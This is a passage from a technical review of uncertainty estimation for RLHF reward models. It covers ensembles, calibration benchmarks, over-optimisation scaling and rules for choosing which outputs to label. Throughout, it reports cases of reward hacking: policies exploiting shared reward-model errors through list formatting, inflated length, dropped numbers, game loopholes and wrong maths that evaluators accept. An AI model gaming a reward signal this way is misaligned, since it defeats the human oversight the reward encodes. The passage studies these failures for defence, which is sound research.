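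The selected summaries were also overrated. Before selection, the largest models gave summaries an average score of 0.67. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored the same summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning would therefore have shown less than half of the gap found with different pretraining.

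As reinforcement learning proceeded, the reward models disagreed even more about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. This supports using ensemble disagreement to choose which responses to label, because it shows that disagreement rises as the policy moves away from the labelled data. However, Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure whether disagreement was highest on the responses with the largest errors.

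#### How much separate pretraining helped

Eisenstein and colleagues then used groups of five reward models to train policies. A larger reward model scored the results. These are its average scores for the helpfulness task when the ensembles used the mean score of 220-million-parameter models:

| KL penalty (β) | Single model | Ensemble differing in fine-tuning | Ensemble differing in pretraining |
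|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice hardly mattered under a strong penalty, but a weak penalty let the policy move further, and separate pretraining then prevented most of the damage. The policy trained with the separately pretrained ensemble still over-optimised, since it got worse between the last two rows.

Larger reward models also helped. With three-billion-parameter reward models, the policies trained with either kind of ensemble kept improving down to a penalty of 0.01, as scored by the larger reward model. However, that larger model was trained on the same labels as the ensembles and may have shared their mistakes. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those labels showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

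These results partly support Gleave and Irving's suggestion that reward models built on one pretrained model are too similar. They also show that using new seeds is a limited fix, since all five pretrained models still had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same text collection.

#### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies had moved far from both the starting policy and the labelled examples. They found five, and the separately pretrained ensembles prevented none of them:

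- On the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the labelled data to roughly 50%. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with its source also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which makes a factual mistake less likely but the summary less useful.

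The lists are the most surprising case because the labels showed no overall preference for them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labelled data. Shared errors can therefore arise without an obvious habit among the labellers. People did slightly prefer longer summaries and more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.

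The evidence that these changes were errors is indirect, because Eisenstein and colleagues judged them by how far the outputs had moved from the labelled examples and didn't ask people to rate them. Some of the lists may have been good answers, but a sixfold increase whatever the question is much harder to defend, and the missing numbers are a clear loss of information.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty usefully for close decisions but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Afrin and Shihab's proof that a shared error cannot be detected from disagreement applies here, so labelling the most disputed pairs would probably have missed much of the problem. Random selection from the policy's current responses would have turned up lists about half the time.

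### Comparing methods on a separate benchmark

An ensemble is only one way to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compared four methods under the same conditions:

- 20 small heads on frozen features
- eight LoRA adapters
- dropout with 20 random masks, applied to a model trained by DPO
- a single linear head with a Laplace approximation

Each method gives every response a score and a margin of error. A prediction comparing two responses counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. If A scores 4 and B scores 1, each with a margin of 1, the ranges are 3 to 5 and 0 to 2, so the prediction is confident. With margins of 2, the ranges overlap and the prediction is not confident.

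The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A developer can lower the confident-false rate simply by widening every margin, but this also lowers the confident-true rate. *RewardUQ* therefore combines them in a ranking score:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

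T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them.

A model with more confident mistakes can still get the higher score. Suppose two reward models each get 100 of 110 pairs right. The first is confident on 40 of its correct predictions and two of its mistakes, and scores 0.33. The second is confident on 70 correct predictions and five mistakes, and scores 0.52. The second might be more useful for filtering training data, but a rule that selects uncertain pairs would miss five of its mistakes, compared with two of the first model's.

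#### Size and starting point

No method was best in every setting, and results depended most on the language model's size and starting point. *RewardUQ* used general-purpose models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods that rely on frozen features improved a lot with the preference-trained versions. With the general-purpose models, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can change the features during training.

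This suggests that the method of calculating uncertainty matters less than whether the network represents the relevant differences between responses. The result could also reflect the amount of data, since the final training sets had only 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and the preference-trained models had already learned from roughly a hundred times as many labels or more.

As the reward models grew, the confident-true rate rose faster than the confident-false rate fell. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains in its ranking score to greater overconfidence in larger models. A developer who moves to a larger reward model may therefore get better average accuracy without an equal reduction in mistakes made with high confidence.

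#### What kind of shift the benchmark tests

The test pairs came from RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. They were separate from the training data, so the comparison tests how well the methods work on new material. The methods kept most of their calibration. *RewardUQ* had chosen settings with a calibration error of at most 0.05 on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the training datasets, and the error on RewardBench was typically below 0.10.

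*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the details of policy training. Because no policy was trained against the reward models, the test responses had not been selected for being overrated. The results therefore describe unfamiliar responses in general, which are probably an easier test than responses shaped by the reward model's errors.

### Results on the most confident half

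*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well uncertainty separates good predictions from bad ones. Its method, UARM, predicts a range of plausible ratings for each response, and a wider range means higher uncertainty. UARM then adjusts the widths so that about 90% of the ratings in a separate calibration set fall inside their ranges.

They compared UARM with twelve other methods on three datasets of rated responses. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how far its predictions were from the ratings. The baseline was an ordinary reward model scored on random halves. The table gives the average absolute error for UARM and three of the alternatives:

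| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.595 | 0.832 | 0.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.167 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.581 | 0.470 | 0.091 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.305 |
| UARM | 0.423 | 0.461 | 0.016 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but the ranking of the other twelve methods varied between them. Conformalized quantile regression, which also predicts and adjusts ranges, was the best of the twelve on HelpSteer and the worst on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its most confident half had a larger average error than a random half. Deep evidential regression, in which one network predicts its own uncertainty, was the worst on HelpSteer and the best on UltraFeedback. A developer therefore couldn't safely choose between these methods using results from another dataset.

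The measure also mixes the accuracy of a method's predictions with the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Each method makes its own predictions, so one may have a low error on its confident half only because its predictions are better everywhere. To separate the two, we would need to know how much each method's error falls from the full test set to its confident half.

UARM's ranges also pose a problem for choosing what to label, because they describe how much ratings vary among similar responses, and much of that variation may be aleatoric. The ranges are still useful for Pan and colleagues' main purpose, which is to give doubtful rewards less weight in policy training. But a rule that labelled the responses with the widest ranges could use its labelling budget on responses whose ratings vary because people's tastes differ.

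The promised 90% coverage also depends on new responses resembling the calibration set. Suppose the ranges contain every rating for a familiar kind of response and half the ratings for an unfamiliar kind. If 20% of responses are unfamiliar, coverage is 90%. If drift raises that share to 50%, coverage falls to 75%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe drift could make the method less reliable. Their main experiments were offline and used calibration data from the same source as the training data.

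### Measurements during reinforcement learning

Very little direct evidence covers policies that have trained against the reward model, which is the case that matters most here. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), nobody had previously measured whether a reward stays calibrated on a policy's own responses during reinforcement learning.

In that experiment, a 27-billion-parameter language model judged whether the policy's answers to mathematics problems were correct, and a specially trained output layer turned each judgement into a probability. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and did not change the adjustment afterwards. The calibration error was 0.074 over the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in training, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same language model's ordinary next-word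 probabilities.

So calibration can survive a change of policy, and how a developer obtains the probabilities matters. But even the better judge missed many individual errors. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time. In the other 41% of groups, training pushed the policy hardest towards a wrong answer.

Calibration was worse in a second run, which used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On the full set of problems, its probabilities had been slightly too low. The same fixed adjustment therefore erred in opposite directions on different mixes of problems, much like the uniform model in the example above.

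In this second run, the judge still gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. It accepted answers that it gave at least even odds, which included 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, they made up about two in five of the answers it accepted. That share stayed steady throughout training, which suggests that the policy wasn't learning to exploit the judge.

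These are encouraging results for mathematics, but the judge was not a reward model trained on preference labels, and the questions had definite answers.

#### When most evaluators accept the same mistake

Longer training can reduce accuracy even on problems with definite answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgement of several language models. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

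This is strong evidence that a policy can find errors shared by most of an ensemble, since the known answers show that the solutions were wrong. If a minority of evaluators still objected, a selection rule could have used that disagreement, but it would have given a higher rank to pairs on which the evaluators split evenly.

Some methods for preventing over-optimisation still assume that uncertainty tracks error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble and variation between human ratings into a measure of uncertainty, and assumes that the size of a reward error is bounded by a function of that measure. This assumption fails when all the ensemble members and raters make the same mistake.

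#### What recalibration can repair

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* suggests correcting overconfidence on hard problems with about a hundred fresh labels. A test on programming problems indicates that this could help. Refitting an adjustment originally fitted to mathematics with 100 labelled programs reduced its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

The adjustment has only two parameters, which shift and stretch all the probabilities together. It can lower the judge's confidence in a whole category of answers, but it can't change how those answers rank. If the judge scores a wrong program above a correct one, the wrong program will still score higher after recalibration. Correcting that mistake requires retraining the judge on labels that expose it.

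## Simulated retraining loops with fresh labels

Labeling the policy's current responses is a natural way to find the reward model's mistakes. Before comparing rules for choosing among these responses, we need to know how much labeling a random sample of them helps. Most of the evidence comes from simulated training loops.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human labellers with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which always labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these labels, then trained a policy against each one.

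Tracking the true score throughout training would take far too many human labels. Measuring a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 labels, and a researcher would need that many each time they measured the score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results well:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

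Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, drops to 0.8 at 100 and reaches zero at about 150.

Best-of-N selection followed a similar formula, with d in place of log d. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for N up to 60,000.

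Larger reward models and more labels both reduced over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

#### A prediction about retraining

The formula also gives a prediction for repeated retraining. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold score rises by

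gain = β × d × log k

In the example above, a KL divergence of 100 means d is 10, and four rounds would raise the gold score from 0.8 to 6.3. The gain is so large because each round stops before over-optimisation sets in. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction and expected it to fail for very short rounds.

They also expected retraining to help with only some errors. The β term mostly reflects reward models' errors on unfamiliar responses, which fresh labels can correct. But choosing high-scoring responses also favours those whose scores were raised by random errors, as in the earlier best-of-16 example. In this analysis, the resulting loss is part of α, and retraining doesn't reduce it.

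The design can't measure errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A simulated labeller that made the same mistake as the human labellers would have given the hand a high gold score.

### Labels from throughout training or only from the start

Games and simulated robot tasks already have a true score, so the labeller can be a simple program that prefers whichever clip scores higher. Christiano and colleagues used such a program to test each part of their method by removing one part at a time. They ran these tests on eight robot tasks with 700 labels each and seven Atari games with about 5,500 labels each.

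"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" included a test in which all the labels were collected at the start of training instead of throughout it. The resulting policies did badly because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same moves.

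In another test, Christiano and colleagues chose outputs at random instead of by ensemble disagreement, still drawing from the policy's recent behaviour. On some tasks, disagreement gave worse results than random selection. They call the variance between reward models a crude approximation of the uncertainty, and would have preferred to estimate how useful each label would be.

Keeping the labels up to date with the policy mattered a great deal, while choosing the most disputed clips had mixed effects. These averages come from only five runs per robot task and three per game, so they could easily miss a small benefit from choosing disputed clips. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues are more favourable to uncertainty-based rules, which they say often seem to do better than random selection.

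Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with labels from contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful. On most of the games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse. These were single runs, but they suggest that simulations somewhat overstate how well a given number of human labels would work.

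#### Why a later team chose at random

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, stopped selecting clips by ensemble disagreement and chose them uniformly at random, because they had found that disagreement did no better and slowed the reward model's updates. Their policies learned first from an expert's recorded play and then from up to 6,800 comparisons, of which 500 came before the main training began.

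They also tested what happens when the labelling stops. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The frozen model never did significantly better than one that kept learning alongside the policy, even though having learned from all the labels beforehand should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because the policy found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while lowering the game score.

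Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, labellers could mark a loophole as bad once the policy used it often enough for it to appear in their clips. Some runs still got worse before they recovered.

Random selection works well here because an error becomes common once the policy exploits it. A batch of 50 random pairs contains 100 clips. If 10% of the policy's clips use a loophole, the batch is almost certain to include at least one of them. If only 1% do, the batch has a 37% chance of including none. Random selection therefore catches an error reliably only after it has begun to spread. That may be acceptable in an Atari game, but it would be a serious weakness where even a few examples of the behaviour could do harm.

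Simulated labels again made the method look better than it was. Human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some labellers had tried to encourage promising moves, and the reward model learned to reward repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

### Four rounds of retraining a language model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a policy against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

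They compared three ways of using the labels:

- training on the latest 1,000 labels only
- training on an equal mix from all rounds, keeping the total the same
- pooling every label so far, which gave 4,000 by the last round

In this comparison, the policy went back to its original starting point before each round.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in all three versions, even at high KL divergences. The version with only the latest labels is the clearest evidence that fresh labels matter, because its reward model learned from the same number of labels in the fourth round as in the first, and the main difference was which policy had written the responses.

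Pooling gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but it used four times as many labels. The equal mix of old and new labels, without the larger total, did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more labels. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 labels, which only the pooled version passed. This supports the explanation, though the two set-ups differed in many ways.

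Wolf and colleagues also checked whether the equal mix should include every prompt exactly once. This helped slightly at moderate KL divergences. Repeated prompts mattered more in the BAL-PM replay, but here a prompt could appear at most four times, each time with responses from a different policy.

#### What remained after four rounds

The gains slowed after three rounds, and every version still over-optimised to some extent after four. Average scores showed only part of the problem, but Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the small model's scores with the gold model's. In every round, the two distributions were close while the policy wrote responses like those most recently labelled, then moved apart as it drifted further. Each set of labels therefore made the reward model reliable only for a limited range of responses.

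Even this measure can miss errors, because it compares the distribution of scores, not the scores of individual responses. Two reward models could produce identical distributions and still rank the responses in opposite orders.

Combining the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than pooling the labels from those rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the models' scores or parameters gave no clear advantage over using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

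#### Policies that did not recover

New labels can correct a reward model without repairing the policy. Wolf and colleagues tested this by starting each round from the previous round's policy instead of the initial one. The policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two. With the same mix of labels, policies that restarted from the initial policy improved in every round.

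They blame a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reinforce. The same loss probably makes fresh labels less useful. If nearly every response has the same fault, both responses in most pairs will have it, and the labels will provide little information about it.

A compromise was to start each round from a blend of the last policy's parameters and the parameters that policy had started from. This steadily improved the average score, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

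Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes short rounds that each continue from the last policy, but Wolf and colleagues ran each round well past the point where the gold score peaked, so these results don't directly test it. The two papers suggest that the timing of labels matters as much as their number. A developer who waits until the damage is obvious before collecting new labels may have to discard the policy.

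### Labelling behaviour close to the current policy

Some training methods store a large amount of past behaviour and learn from it repeatedly. If the labelling pool includes the whole store, much of the pool comes from earlier policies. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why uncertainty-based rules often do little better than random selection. For example, three reward models may disagree most about behaviour the policy stopped producing long ago, and labelling that behaviour does little to improve the current policy.

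Their remedy is to choose pairs at random from the most recent behaviour, which in most tasks means the last ten recorded attempts. They added this change alone to PEBBLE, an existing method that uses ensemble disagreement to select pairs from a larger store. On three simulated walking and running tasks, the policies learned considerably more from the same number of labels. Taking 20% or 50% of the pairs from the full store made the results worse.

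Hu and colleagues also tested a full method that trains the policy more heavily on recent behaviour and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of final scores over five runs. The last column is for a policy trained directly on the true reward.

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE, by disagreement | Full method, by recency | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
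| Walker walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Humanoid stand, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Door open, 3,000 (% success) | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

The gain on Walker walk is large, but the other gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The effect of the choice of labels also can't be separated from that of the other two changes using this table. The test on the three walking and running tasks is better evidence for the effect of recency.

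Hu and colleagues support their argument with a bound on how wrong the policy's estimates of future reward can be:

value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + learning error

Here ε is the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1. This is a good reason to make the reward model accurate on the current policy's behaviour. But the next update changes the policy, and the bound does not limit the error if the new policy moves towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

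Hu and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise when each round uses newly generated behaviour, which is how Wolf and colleagues collected their pairs. For language models, it mainly affects developers who choose responses to label from a stored pool of old ones.

#### Adding uncertainty and variety

In 2025, Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, combined recency with two other criteria. Their rule selects pairs in three steps:

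1. It samples past attempts that the current policy would be relatively likely to repeat, and cuts them into pairs of clips.
2. It discards every pair for which all the reward models predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted preference.
3. It groups the top pairs by how the predicted rewards of the two clips differ over time, and sends one typical pair from each group for labelling.

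In the earlier example, the predictions for pair 2 run from 0.10 to 0.90, a gap of 0.80. The gap for pair 1 is 0.04. DUO discards pair 3 at the second step, however many labels are available, whereas ensemble disagreement only ranks it last.

DUO did better than five other methods on most of seven simulated control tasks. It did slightly worse than the method of Hu and colleagues on Cheetah run and about as well as the others on Door open, where it needed only about 2,760 labels. Removing any of its three criteria made the results worse, so uncertainty can apparently help once the selection rule concentrates on relevant behaviour.

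The timing of the labels also affected the results. DUO's third step often selects fewer pairs than planned, which spreads the labels over more of the training run. On one task, when Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' labels in the same way, those methods all improved, but DUO stayed ahead.

The labels in these tests came from a program that knew the true reward. There was also a small trial labeled by one person, with 150 labels per method. In it, DUO taught a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave a leg in all ten attempts, while the robot trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The result is encouraging, but with only one person labeling, the trial didn't test how the rule would cope with disagreement between people.

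Both papers measured how well the policy performed, not how many of the reward model's errors the labels exposed. A rule for choosing outputs to label can do well on that measure and still leave the reward model wrong about outputs the policy rarely produces.

### When a new policy uses the same reward model

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this weakness in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model and a policy together, labelling random pairs of the policy's behaviour as the policy changed. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward model had learned the task, the new policy should have done about as well as the first.

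On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, every reward model received 2,000 labels in 50 batches, but how long the policy trained between batches varied. Longer training improved this first policy, but new policies trained with the resulting reward models performed worse. Each setting included ten reward models and five new policies per model.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels became too concentrated on good performance. With eight million training steps, the first policy soon ran well, so most of the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with one million steps the clips ranged from poor running to good. A new policy starts by moving at random, and a reward model trained on few clips of clumsy movement may guide it poorly.

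This is a problem for the advice to label only recent behaviour. Labels on outputs close to the current policy's are the most useful for its next update, but the reward model may become unreliable for a policy that changes in a different way. This would not show up in the first policy's score.

The effect did not appear in every environment. In a small grid world, longer training did not significantly harm the new policies. In another, where the policy had to stay inside one of two rooms, new policies trained on a single reward model often failed. The labels covered the other room poorly, and the model sometimes gave it very high rewards by mistake. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures, because separate models rarely made the same large error in the same place.

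The language model results are more reassuring. When Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its starting point, it had to learn again from a reward model trained partly or wholly on later responses, and it still improved from round to round. The reset policy was already a competent language model and probably changed in similar ways each time, whereas the new policies on HalfCheetah began with random movements. A different language model or a stronger training method might lead to responses unlike any that had been labeled.

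Pooling labels from all rounds should reduce this risk, because it keeps comparisons from the early policy as well as the latest one. McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers also train new policies from scratch on the finished reward model. This would be a useful check before a developer reuses a reward model to train or monitor the next version of a system.

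## Simulated comparisons of rules during training

Retraining on the policy's recent outputs helps even when developers choose those outputs at random, so a selection rule is worth using only if it adds to that gain. Four groups have compared rules with random selection using simulated labellers, and their main results conflict. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that a good rule could cut the number of labels needed by a factor of ten. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, matched a conventional training run with less than a tenth of its labels. Melikidze and colleagues found that labelling the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than labelling random ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent advantage for the rule it tested.

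The experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| Experiment | Who writes the candidates | Who labels | Does the policy change? | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | One fixed model, 100 per prompt | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | No | Win rate of best-of-100, by the same labeller |
| Asghari and colleagues | The current 9B policy, 16 per prompt | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes, after every 64 labels | Win rate of the policy, by the same labeller |
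| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 fixed models | Qwen3 235B | No | Benchmarks for a new reward model and a new policy |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | The current policy, 1.7B to 7B | Several reward models and GPT-5 models | Yes | Win rate by the same judge, and seven benchmarks |

Only two of the four let the policy change while it was writing the candidates, so only those two test selection under drift.

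### Uncertain pairs and promising responses

In the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, wrote 100 responses to each prompt. A selection rule chose two of them, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro labelled one as preferred. This simulated labeller was deliberately inconsistent, drawing each label at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability. If it labelled the same pair twice, the two labels would agree only 62% of the time on average, about as often as if it had a 75% chance of preferring one particular response each time.

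The labels were used to train only a small reward model, while Gemini Nano stayed fixed. The reward model then picked the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The score was the labeller's average probability of preferring that pick to a single ordinary response.

Infomax, which selects the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble, did very well at first but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which selects responses that might be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax wasted labels on poor responses. The score depends only on the response ranked first out of 100, so learning whether a poor response is the 60th or the 80th best does not improve it.

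The results for Boltzmann exploration, a simpler rule, support this explanation. It uses one reward model, with no estimate of uncertainty, and tends to pick the responses with the highest predicted scores. It also learned faster than random selection, so part of the benefit comes just from labelling the kind of response that best-of-100 will later select. Double Thompson sampling did better still, which suggests that the uncertainty estimates helped too.

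Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that random selection reached with 30,000. This comparison probably overstates the saving, because every reward model trained only on the most recent 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling could still train on all of its labels at that point, while random selection had dropped nearly 90% of its own. The dropped labels had already shaped the reward model's parameters, but random selection would probably do better if a developer kept every label.

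The ensemble predicted single labels no better than one reward model did, but it did much better on a test that took two queries, repeated them in random order, and measured the probability each model gave to the whole sequence of labels. A model that is unsure only because it lacks data should give a high probability to repeats of the same query getting similar labels, whichever label that is. The disagreement among the ensemble's members was therefore meaningful, though it may not have been greatest where the reward model was wrong.

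The best rule may also depend on who reads the responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two settings in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. A live chatbot sometimes offers a user two answers to choose from, and the rule should then pick two good ones. Paid labellers can read poor answers without harm, and only the final policy matters. Liu and colleagues argue that double Thompson sampling was designed for live use, although Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated it as if it were meant for paid labelling. Oversight mostly relies on paid labelling, where avoiding low-scoring responses only leaves unchecked the ones that were scored too low.

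### Separating online training from selection

Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters in four ways:

- **Offline:** label responses from the starting policy, then train the reward model and the policy once.
- **Periodic:** retrain both from their starting points after every 25,600 labels, using responses from the latest policy.
- **Online:** update both after every 64 labels, choosing two of the policy's 16 responses to each prompt at random.
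- **Information-directed:** do the same, but choose the two responses with the highest variance across an ensemble.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the gain from going online with the gain from selection, so it doesn't estimate what a selection rule contributes alone. Comparing the online and information-directed methods isolates the effect of selection almost completely. The two methods also use different heads on the reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex head didn't help the other methods. They describe both gains as enormous, but they show the gain from selection only as a gap between two curves and don't give a figure for the labels it saves.

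The gain from going online depended on a change that kept training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. They raise or lower a response's probability in proportion to a signal, p − 0.5, where p is the response's predicted chance of beating the one it is compared with. If p is 0.6, the signals for the two responses are +0.1 and −0.1. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both signals, which they call an affirmative nudge. A constant of 0.01 would change them to +0.11 and −0.09. Both online methods used the nudge, which made random selection a strong baseline. Without the nudge, a rule might have looked better just by delaying the collapse.

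Developers who use human labellers may find it hard to get the same gains. By 20,000 labels, the online methods had updated their models more than 300 times, while the periodic method hadn't yet retrained. If human labels arrived in weekly batches, developers would have to choose each batch with a reward model that was thousands of labels out of date, which would probably weaken both gains.

Some published examples suggest how the variance rule reduces the number of labels needed. In one, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random pairs from a single policy will often contain the same answer twice, and a label on such a pair is nearly useless. A developer could avoid some of this waste without an ensemble by choosing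 two responses that differ in meaning. This method would have been a useful baseline.

#### How the network represents uncertainty

Both Google DeepMind teams estimate uncertainty with an epistemic neural network. This kind of network takes the prompt, the response and a third input, z, which selects one of several plausible reward functions. If the labels already determine a response's score, the score hardly changes with z. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simple version in which z selects one of ten small heads on frozen features.

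In the version used by Asghari and colleagues, z runs from 0 to 100. Setting it to 0 gives the main score, which trains the policy. Each other value gives

score = main score + fixed random network + trained network

with a different pair of small networks for each z. Suppose the fixed network for z = 7 adds 2 points to a response. If people have labelled many similar responses, the trained network will have learned to subtract about 2 points, and this member will agree with the rest. If they haven't, the 2 points remain and the member disagrees. The extra networks add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

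The labels also train the language model underneath the main score, so its features can improve as the policy changes. But every member of the ensemble includes the main score and so shares any error in it. The random networks reveal the error only if the response looks unfamiliar. In the earlier warmth example, a flattering answer looks just like the kind and useful answers people have labelled, so the random parts would cancel and the variance would be low.

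#### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match a billion offline labels with a million of its own, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts and collected one label for each, so the projection goes five times beyond that number for their own method and 5,000 times beyond it for the offline one. It depends on fitting this formula to each method's results:

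win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one, and this ratio holds far beyond the range of the data.

The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, every rule's win rate appeared to level off, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. The win rate of a nine-billion-parameter policy may level off too.

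The same simulated labeller trained and graded all these policies, so much of the measured gain could have come from learning the labeller's mistakes. The paper includes an example that anyone can check, an arithmetic question that the offline policy got wrong and the information-directed policy got right, but a single example can't rule this out.

### Pairing strong responses with weak ones

Melikidze and colleagues compared rules by the datasets they produce. Thirty models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts, and each rule chose one pair of answers per prompt. A 235-billion-parameter language model scored the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and labeled the one with the higher average score as preferred. In a separate check, its labels matched human preferences 62.7% of the time. The researchers then used each dataset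 to train a new reward model and, separately, an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO.

Their two quality-gap rules differ in how they find a strong response and a weak one. Suppose an ensemble gives three responses these scores:

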